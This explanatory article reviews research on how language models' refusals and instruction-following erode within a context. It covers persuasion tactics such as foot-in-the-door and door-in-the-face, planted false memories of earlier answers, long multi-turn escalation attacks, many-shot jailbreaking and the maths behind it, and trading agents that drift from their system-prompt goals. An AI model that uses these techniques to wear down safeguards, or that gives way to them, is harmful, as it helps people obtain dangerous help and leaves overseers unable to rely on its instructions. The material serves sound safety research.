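Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The target request was for help in making a regulated substance. The researchers used six substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so that compliance could move in either direction. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version of the prompt, with the principle or without it:

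3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Compliance averaged 35.3% without the principles and 51.3% with them. The largest rise came from the foot-in-the-door technique, labelled "commitment" in the paper, in which the context already contained an easier request of the same kind and an answer that granted it. Compliance rose by 36 points with this technique, from 47% to 83%, and by about 12 points on average with the other six principles.

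Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle. Compliance in their control conversations ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, even though the models and substances were the same for every principle. That 38-point gap comes from the wording of the control prompts and is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles.

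The cause of the rise for commitment is also hard to identify. The control conversations went straight to the target request, while the others first included an exchange on the same subject in which the assistant complied. The rise could have come from the extra exchange, its subject, or the compliance. Jordan adds that the earlier compliance was scripted, so the models were not continuing from a choice of their own. They may have been keeping to what looked like their own policy, or they may have copied the earlier answer as an example. Freedman and Fraser included a call in which the caller asked for nothing, but this experiment has no equivalent.

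### Nine models and four openings

Jordan's study does include such controls. It tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a kind of institution, for example which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Models often decline to answer such questions. Every conversation ended with one of these small requests, and only the opening differed:

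- In the direct condition, the small request was the whole conversation.
- In the door-in-the-face condition, the user first asked for a larger version: a ranking of every institution of that kind, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed.
- In the harmless-question condition, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution, which the model answered.
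- In the unrelated-refusal condition, the user first made the large request belonging to a different question.

Each model received each question ten times per condition. Two judge models from other companies labelled each final reply, which counted as compliance only if both agreed that the model had given the opinion. The table shows compliance rates as percentages. The last column comes from a second run, in which the direct rates differed from those in the first run by at most about two percentage points.

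| Model | Direct | After a harmless question | After the larger version | After an unrelated large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
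| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The door-in-the-face technique raised compliance by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models had answered the direct question about equally often. It raised compliance on four of the five Anthropic models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. There is no sign that the effect depends consistently on a model's size or age.

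The harmless question is the most relevant test of whether conversations in general wear models down. A friendly question and a helpful answer lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points and by 17.8 on average. Compliance should have risen if every earlier exchange made a model a little more accommodating.

This is good evidence against a general rule that more conversation means less resistance, because the rule fails on these questions. Perhaps a factual question leads a model to treat the conversation as one about facts, and so to decline an opinion it can't support. But the experiment covers only one earlier exchange, and the fortieth might have a different effect. The drop in compliance also didn't recur when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks, where a harmless opening made no difference or slightly raised compliance. The experiment doesn't measure commitment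 to a developer's instruction either, because the refusals came from the models' training. The system prompt only told them to be helpful and to reply naturally.

Both studies tested the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini. In Meincke's commitment condition, answering an earlier request raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's study, answering an earlier question cut compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%. The target requests differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the main difference seems to be that the model had already granted a lesser version of the target request in Meincke's study and had only answered an innocent question in Jordan's. In the 1966 study, too, the small request worked best when it resembled the large one.

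### Why retreating works on some requests and not others

Door-in-the-face combines a refusal with a concession, and starting with an unrelated large request tests the effect of the refusal alone. On all nine models, compliance was higher after the larger version of the same request than after an unrelated one, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. So the models respond to the user's concession, as people do. They differ in how they react to having just refused something. An unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, made no clear difference on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered it on the other five, including Haiku 4.5, where it fell from 31% to almost zero.

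The result for Opus 5 is harder to interpret because the model often didn't fully refuse the large request. The judges recorded a clean refusal in only 57.5% of its conversations, and four of the 15 first replies that Jordan read by hand gave the entire ranking. Opus 5 gave the small opinion 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. A user who asks for one name after receiving the whole ranking isn't really using the door-in-the-face technique. Restricting the comparison to clean refusals still leaves a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting. But this estimate is less trustworthy than the original one, because it selects conversations by how the model responded during the experiment.

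Jordan then tried the technique on requests from ten public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model showed a significant gain. Opus 5, which had shown a large gain earlier, showed a loss of 13.3 points, though with only 30 requests the true change could well be zero. In conversations where the models had refused the large request, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 16 points less and Gemini 3 Flash 28 points less.

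Most of the benchmark refusals were for requests for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the 60 questions asked only for a judgement. To test whether this mattered, Jordan had 265 of the refused requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of these on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. This is convincing evidence that the refusals depended on what the model had to produce, although some of the change could come from the new phrasing, because Jordan did not test rewordings that still asked for the usable content.

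Jordan's explanation is that a model keeps to the policy in its previous reply, but only for requests that the policy covers. A model that declines to rank every advertising agency usually does so because it doesn't know enough to call any ranking correct. It can still name one agency as an opinion without contradicting that reason. A model that declines to write a piece of code has refused the code itself, so its refusal also covers a shorter version.

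This accounts well for the difference between the two sets of requests, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved in opposite directions on the same 60 questions. Jordan attributes that to how each model family reacts to an earlier refusal, which describes the difference more than it explains it. The backfire probably didn't happen because the models recognized the tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies mentioned one. Models can notice persuasion tactics, though. Meincke and colleagues found that a model had remarked on the user's flattery in its reasoning.

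Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, so they lie close to Opus 5's limits. Questions chosen the same way for Gemini might have produced a gain with that model.

### An answer the model never gave

If consistency with earlier replies matters, it should be possible to change a model's answer by telling it that it gave a different one before. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested this with eight models and 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, which they described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as having switched if it now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

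| Model | Described as the model's own answer | As the user's | As another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |

These three older models were much more likely to adopt a position when it was presented as their own earlier answer than when it was presented as another AI's. GPT-4o's result depended on the wording. In a test with 20 of the dilemmas, it adopted the position 81% of the time when the sentence began with "Note that" and referred to "your" previous answer. Without "Note that" the figure was 24%, and without "your" it was 13%.

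A planted memory swayed the other five models less often: GPT-5.4 in 12% of cases, Phi-4 in 18%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, GPT-5.4-mini in 20% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. They still favoured answers presented as their own over another AI's, by 5 to 27 points. Some preference of this kind is reasonable, since a model's own earlier answer might reflect a full consideration of the question, so it is hard to say how large the preference should be.

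Wang and Koch then argued against the planted position in every case where it had worked. Seven of the models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Wang and Koch compare this with people who defend a position because they have committed to it. The design doesn't really support that comparison, because the counterargument came in a separate request that repeated the sentence about the earlier answer but left out the reply in which the model had adopted the position. The model therefore had no commitment of its own in the context to defend, and the results measure how well the planted sentence's influence held up against an argument.

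According to the self-perception account, people have to observe themselves doing something, but for a model, at least an older one, a sentence claiming that it did so can be enough. If an agent works from a summary of its own history, and the summary wrongly records that the agent had already decided to make an exception to a rule, the agent might be more likely to make another, though none of these studies tested that.

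### How long does a refusal last?

Consistency can also protect a model. Jordan cites an analysis by Singhania and colleagues of simulated attacks over several turns, in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Much of that difference may not be due to the refusal, because a model is most likely to refuse at once when a request is plainly harmful, and it would probably have kept refusing such a request anyway.

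Experiments that insert refusals avoid this problem, because the researchers decide which conversations contain one. Wei and colleagues added made-up examples of refusals to the context and found that attacks succeeded less often. Jordan's unrelated refusals had a similar effect on five of the nine models, and on the benchmark requests they lowered compliance for every model with enough requests to judge. An early refusal therefore makes the next one more likely for most models, though Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 remain exceptions on the opinion questions.

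The protection doesn't seem to hold over longer conversations. Gradually escalating from harmless to harmful requests can weaken refusals, and apparently repeating the same request can too. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used a second copy of the model under test to simulate a user. In each conversation, the simulated user pursued one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or the construction of weapons, for up to 101 turns. Both sides' messages count as turns, so the 101st turn is the model's 51st reply. A separate safety classifier judged every reply.

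| Model and goal | Safe replies at turn 1 | At turn 11 | At turn 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

To get the figures at turn 11, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every turn and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, repeating this ten times. For turn 101, they sampled 2,500 single conversations per model and goal. Most of the decline came early. On the medical goal, Llama lost 57 points between its first and sixth replies and only 21 more over the next 45.

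These shares don't give the chance of a first failure, because the conversations continued after an unsafe reply. If a model that has once complied tends to go on complying, the share of safe replies will fall even when each refusal is as firm as the last. Llama's early decline on the medical goal would follow from a constant 15.5% chance of a first unsafe reply at each step, provided that no conversation recovered:

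0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43.

At turn 101, 22% of replies were safe. Hardly any would have been if every conversation had the same constant chance of turning unsafe at each turn and none recovered. Either some conversations were much more resistant than others, or the model often returned to refusing.

Salmani and Lewis say that conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grow together, and that their experiments don't separate them. As the conversations went on, the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer and the model's replies as less safe, so more openly harmful messages can't be the whole explanation. But a message can look innocent and still pursue the same goal. The classifier may also have rated late replies more severely because of the conversation around them, and no human checked its labels. The study used only two goals and included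 no conversations in which fifty neutral exchanges came before the harmful request. It therefore shows that these three models gave way under persistence, but it doesn't show why.

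## Why can many examples of a behaviour override an instruction?

In the experiments on escalating requests, one earlier reply that granted something similar often made a model more likely to grant the next request. A context window can hold hundreds of such replies, each an example of how the assistant in that conversation behaves. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to examples in its context, without any change to its weights. For example, if a context lists ten English words with their French translations and then an eleventh word alone, the model will usually add the French, even without an instruction to translate.

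Developers rely on this ability to show a model what they want, but it becomes a problem when the examples contradict the system prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traced part of the effect to what the examples have in common. Models in that study became more likely to produce a stock phrase after seeing it in worked maths problems, and most of that increase disappeared when the researchers masked a separator that recurred in the examples.

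### From a few examples to hundreds

Researchers first studied in-context learning with a handful of examples, because context windows were short. By 2024 they were long enough for many-shot contexts, which hold dozens to hundreds of examples of one behaviour. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that many harmless examples can override biases from a model's original training, which a few examples can't do.

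Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that examples can override safety training in a similar way. They filled the context with made-up exchanges in which an assistant gave answers that models normally refuse to give. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to give such an answer itself, and this trend continued up to hundreds of exchanges in the most widely used commercial models of the time.

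The relationship was regular enough to write down as a power law. If *p* is the probability that the model produces the demonstrated response and *n* is the number of examples, then roughly

−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*a*)

The left side is zero when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. *C* is the left side's value after one example, and *a* sets how quickly that value falls as examples accumulate. Each time the number of examples, *n*, doubles, the left side shrinks by the same factor.

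The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Examples | *C* = 8, *a* = 0.4 | *C* = 16, *a* = 0.4 | *C* = 8, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 7% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 64 | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| 256 | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Doubling *C* makes the behaviour thousands of times less likely after one example, so a developer who tested the model with short contexts would think the problem solved. But it only multiplies the number of examples needed for any given probability by

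2^(1/0.4) ≈ 5.7

which delays the effect without removing it. Halving *a* is more effective, because it squares the number needed: the model reaches 7% after 256 examples instead of 16. According to Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, earlier attempts to train the weakness away had changed only the starting level, whereas their own training also flattened the slope.

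A power law describes the trend but doesn't explain it. The trend is in the probability of a particular piece of text, which researchers use as a stand-in for whether the model would misbehave.

### Evidence about which behaviour is in force

One explanation treats the examples as evidence. The text so far might come from a conversation with an assistant that behaves as usual, or from one with an assistant of a different character. A model that predicts the next words well has to take both possibilities into account, and every example makes one of them more plausible. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into an equation. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

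log odds of the demonstrated behaviour = *b* + γ × *n*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log odds before any examples, which is strongly negative for behaviour that training has suppressed. γ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and α sets how much less the later ones count. If α were zero, the hundredth example would count as much as the first.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is −8, γ is 1 and α is 0.4. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.03% with no examples, 1% after 8, 6% after 16, 50% after 32 and 98% after 64. Plotted against the number of examples, this gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top. The two possibilities are equally likely when the log odds reach zero, at

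*n*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)) = 8^(1/0.6) = 32 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues point out that this switch can be sudden. A model might almost never misbehave when tested with 8 examples but do so nearly every time with 64.

In the equation, *b* stays constant as the conversation goes on, so whatever holds the behaviour back counts for as much at the sixty-fourth example as at the first. On this account, commitment falls because the examples accumulate and outweigh the instruction, not because the instruction itself weakens. For a developer, many-shot contexts still wear the instruction down, but the explanation affects what should help. If the instruction is intact, adding examples of obedience should shift the odds back, because each example counts towards the behaviour it fits. The experiments didn't test this prediction, since all the examples in each context supported the same behaviour.

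Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. Each set matched one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and half the questions called for "yes" so that a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. They placed up to 128 questions answered in character in the context, then measured the probability that the model would answer the next one in character too.

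They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In the theory, this changes *b* but not the evidence, so it should shift the whole curve left or right. It did so unless the added direction was too large, in which case the model's answers moved towards chance.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones across five personalities, and its predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. Two other small models gave similar results, as did a task with deliberately swapped labels for financial news. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also followed the equation, but it was no safer here, since it switched after only a few examples.

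These correlations are for data held back from the fitting, which makes them more convincing. But the researchers held back only some steering strengths, and they had fitted the equation to the same numbers of examples at other strengths. Predicting the effect of 128 examples from the effect of 8 would be harder and more useful. The researchers also chose personalities they expected the models to adopt fully within 128 examples. They added the discount α because earlier measurements had followed a power law; it doesn't come from Bayes' rule. One could defend it by arguing that examples from a single source are never fully independent, but the researchers didn't test that.

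An older comparison gives reason for caution about the theory. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related Bayesian formula, a power law and two other curves to seven models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula predicted best when they trained small models from scratch and fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the points. They conclude that their results are compatible with models being Bayesian learners but do not prove it.

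Extrapolation depends on which curve is right. In the two invented cases, the power law gives 7% at 16 examples and the Bayesian equation gives 6%, but at 64 examples they give 22% and 98%.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted probability still rose to its ceiling. This resembles a larger *C* in the power law.

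Some evidence from inside models also indicates that contrary examples don't simply erase the right answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples, some of which were corrupted. When this led a model to a wrong answer, the model seemed to have encoded both rules and then failed to settle on the correct one. The paper identifies separate parts of the models that contribute to creating the conflict and to resolving it. However, the conflict was between two rules learned from examples, not between examples and an instruction.

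### Fifty replies that ignore an instruction

In the personality tests, the examples had to overcome habits from training. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested examples directly against an instruction. The user's first message told the model how to answer every question, for instance always with "USA". Next came 1 to 50 questions with scripted assistant replies that all broke the instruction, for instance by answering "EU". The user then asked a new question, and the researchers checked whether the model followed the instruction or copied the replies.

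The tests covered 13 models, with 420 trials for each model and instruction. Some instructions called for one fixed answer. Others called for a full reply of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the scripted replies were in French. The table shows eight of the models. The "average" columns show how often a model followed the instruction across all the context lengths. The "half" columns show the smallest tested number of contrary replies at which the model followed the instruction no more than half the time.

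| Model | Fixed answer: average | Fixed answer: half | Full reply: average | Full reply: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

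GPT-5.2 and Hermes ran without step-by-step reasoning in these tests. Several models abandoned a fixed answer after a single contrary reply, when the instruction was only a few lines back, so its distance can't be the reason. Context length may have contributed for the models that kept the answer until the sixteenth or forty-third reply, because it grew along with the number of examples.

Llama 3.3 was an exception, still giving the fixed answer 95% of the time after 50 contrary replies. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this. General ability doesn't explain it, because scores on a hard science test did not reliably predict how well a model kept to its instruction.

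Most models kept following the instruction longer when the replies were full and varied than when each was the same word. The researchers thought this could be because a full reply requires the model to deal with the question, or because it differs from the replies before it. To test which mattered, they had three models sort each question into science or humanities, which requires reading it but produces a one-word answer. The models stopped following the instruction about as easily as with a fixed answer. When they instead had to state varied facts about an unrelated topic, they followed it at least as well as with full replies. Variety in the output therefore seems to matter more than attention to the question. This fits the earlier finding that models learn from the parts that examples share, because when every reply is "EU", the shared part is the entire reply.

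The content of the instruction also mattered. On average, models followed an instruction to say they love being helpful 32% of the time, and an instruction to say they hate it 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its training and 6% of the time when they conflicted with it. In Bayesian terms, training had given it a strong starting preference, which the examples had to overcome when the instruction agreed with that preference but not when it conflicted. The pattern did not hold everywhere, since the average gap was only 4 points with full replies, and Kimi K2 followed the instructions that went against its training much more often.

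Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's average for fixed answers from at most 17% to 64%, and Hermes-4's from 2% to 68%. Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one, much as DeepSeek did in the long argument about traffic lights.

Asking a model whether it will keep following an instruction is not a reliable way to find out. When the researchers asked each model what it would do just before the last question, Llama 3.3 predicted in only 14% of cases that it would follow the instruction, and about a fifth of its predictions were right.

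Under OpenAI's rules, the models were wrong to follow the earlier replies, because assistant messages have no authority. A person in the model's place might still reason that a user who asked for "USA", received "EU" fifty times and never complained has stopped caring. That reasoning is weaker for the models that switched after one reply. The instruction also came from the user, and the models might have followed one in the system prompt more reliably.

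### How examples differ from a repeated claim

When a context contains fifty replies that go against an instruction, each answers a different question and so gives a little more evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves. Stating a single claim fifty times, by contrast, adds no evidence after the first statement.

Examples also bear on an instruction more directly than repeated claims do. Suppose a system prompt forbids quoting prices, and a user keeps repeating that the prices are public. The model may come to rate that claim as true and still refuse to quote them, because the instruction doesn't depend on whether the prices are secret. An example in which the assistant quotes a price shows the forbidden behaviour, in the same kind of message the model is about to write.

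Repeated claims and repeated examples of a behaviour also differ in when they have the most effect. When people hear a claim repeatedly, the first repetition increases their belief the most. In the invented Bayesian case, the first 8 examples add about one percentage point and the next 24 add 49. A short test should therefore detect most of the effect of a repeated claim but could miss nearly all the effect of repeated behaviour.

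Camassa and Shiller's results complicate this a little. Identical replies had a stronger effect than varied ones, so the effect evidently doesn't come from variety in the examples. Simple copying of a recurring word may explain much of the effect of fixed answers, which is closer to mere repetition than the Bayesian account suggests. The results for full replies are a better guide to agents, because an agent rarely repeats the same one-word action fifty times.

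### Agents that continue their own pattern

After an hour of work, an agent may have hundreds of its own past decisions in its context, each of them an example. Arike and colleagues studied the effect of these examples in their simulated stock-trading job, with four 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each stock fitted only one of these goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

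In the first test, the agent traded for 30 steps under pressure to abandon its goal. It received emails from unhappy investors and news of rivals who were doing better, but never a direct order to change. If it drifted, it received news articles praising the new direction. On a scale where 1 is complete drift, agents whose system prompt just stated the goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which said that this was the agent's only goal and to ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case.

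The second test was harder. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers then measured drift over the next 10 steps. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. All four models were worse at selling than at buying, so they often drifted by keeping stocks they should have sold.

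The agent followed its system prompt throughout the profit phase, and its earlier trades became a bad example only when the goal changed. A record of correct behaviour can therefore work against an instruction to stop that behaviour. It can also help an agent keep following an instruction. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents given the emphatic prompt did well in the first test because they could keep copying their own early, correct trades.

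The researchers then tried to find the cause by changing the profit phase in three ways.

- They replaced it with filler of the same length. Drift was much lower than in the original runs for almost every measure, and it rose only slightly with longer filler, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it.
- They replaced the agent's side of it with nonsense. The agents drifted more as these replies accumulated. An agent that only copied the nonsense could not trade at all and would score the maximum.
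- They swapped histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced. Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's, which it had never done after its own.

The filler result is good evidence that length is not the main cause of drift in these models. The nonsense result shows that a pattern in an agent's past replies can take over its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the same process caused the original drift. Models that drifted more in one test tended to drift more in the other, but most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Most of the differences after the swap were not significant either.

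### Agents that inherit a drifting record

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If an agent has $80 of its $100 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Drift ranges from 0, when all the money is in the right stocks, to 1, when it is all in the wrong ones. The earlier score added up purchases over the whole run, but this one measures only the agent's current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

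Under the same kind of pressure for 30 steps, all the newer models showed practically no drift. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted. Judged by this test alone, later training appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini trade for 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal. A newer model took over for the next 10 steps with the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini mostly named the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

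All the takeovers in this test started from one run of GPT-4o mini, so they can't show how often a typical record would mislead a new agent. The new agent also inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, which it has to sell before its score can reach zero. In a related test, several models spent new money correctly but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift, because the system prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. But an agent that keeps its predecessor's stocks isn't necessarily copying its behaviour. When the researchers left the sentence about the whole budget out of the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer kept perfectly to the goal, which suggests that part of the problem was unclear wording.

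In that related test, the agents had to pursue lower emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini ran the emissions phase and the first 10 steps after it, and then a newer model took over. Most models drifted more after the longer phase, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift in the 32-step version.

In a goal-reversal test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to make lowering emissions the goal, and the model continued for 10 more steps with its own history in context. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the only instruction in their context was now to lower emissions. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. Menon and colleagues had expected a model's own messages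 to be especially influential, but the test can't confirm this because it had no matching run in which a model inherited the same 15 steps from another model.

The researchers tested whether the models that best respect the ranking of system prompt over user are also the ones that resist drift. They added a user message that openly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their results elsewhere. Qwen3-235B was next best, even though it drifted badly after a takeover. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly obeyed the user, yet it switched goals without trouble in the reversal test. With so few models, these results are weak evidence of how the two abilities relate in general, but they do show that a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. A possible reason is that a history of drift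 contains no instruction for the model to rank against the system prompt. Training a model to reject a user's conflicting instruction may not prepare it for a history in which the assistant behaves differently.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which an agent orders the queue in an emergency room and must put insured patients first while receiving messages that urge it to go by medical need. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio, and an agent can correct the order in one step, so a bad record may have less lasting effect.

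None of this establishes that inherited drift builds up example by example. *ContextEcho* (2026), which had models continue other agents' coding sessions, found a change of manner already present a tenth of the way through, with a slight decline after that. In the trading tests, a longer record meant more examples, more text and usually more of the wrong stocks. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the examples by fixing the length of the inherited record and the portfolio at takeover, then varying how many of the recorded steps broke the instruction. If the examples work as evidence, the new agent should keep to its goal while obedient steps predominate, then abandon it quite suddenly once the share of disobedient steps passes some threshold.

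## Does an instruction fade in a long context when nothing argues against it?

In Arike and colleagues' trading experiment, context length alone had little effect on the agents' drift. But there is an arithmetic reason to expect some effect, even if no user objects to the instruction and no earlier reply breaks it.

### An instruction's share of attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To process a token, a transformer combines information from the tokens before it, in a step called attention. It gives each token in the context a score for its relevance to the current one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the weight of token *j* is

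e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₙ))

The model repeats this step in each of its layers, with different scores every time.

If all the attention scores are equal, every token gets the same weight. A 500-token system prompt receives 50% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 50,000. This is the simplest form of dilution, and it happens even though nobody has deleted or contradicted the prompt.

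The scores in a trained model are far from equal, though. Suppose every token in the system prompt scores 4.6 points higher than every other token. Because e^4.6 is about 99, each of the 500 prompt tokens gets as much attention as 99 tokens outside the prompt, and the prompt gets 50% of the attention even in the context of 50,000 tokens. A model can therefore counteract dilution if it has learned to give instructions high enough scores.

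According to Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models kept less closely to a persona in the system prompt after only a few rounds of dialogue. They blamed declining attention to the prompt and proposed a way to increase it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Personas?* that Li's experiment had two models talking to each other. Each model could have picked up the other's manner, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the partner.

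### Two prompts followed by the same text

Xiang tested models without a conversation partner, measuring how much a prompt still affects a model's internal state as text accumulates. Each test compared two prompts, such as a Wikipedia sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, each followed by the same human-written text. At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. Because the text after the prompts was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts.

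Xiang used small models: three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and two of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The prompts in the main test averaged 26 to 32 tokens, and the text after them ran to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

The difference between the hidden states shrank roughly as

*t*^(−α)

where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. Pure dilution would give an α of 1. In the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At an α of 0.6, each doubling of the text leaves 66% of the difference, and going from 16 tokens to 1,024 leaves about 8%. Pure dilution would leave 1.6%.

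A larger change to the prompt left a larger trace, but the trace faded at about the same rate. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences.

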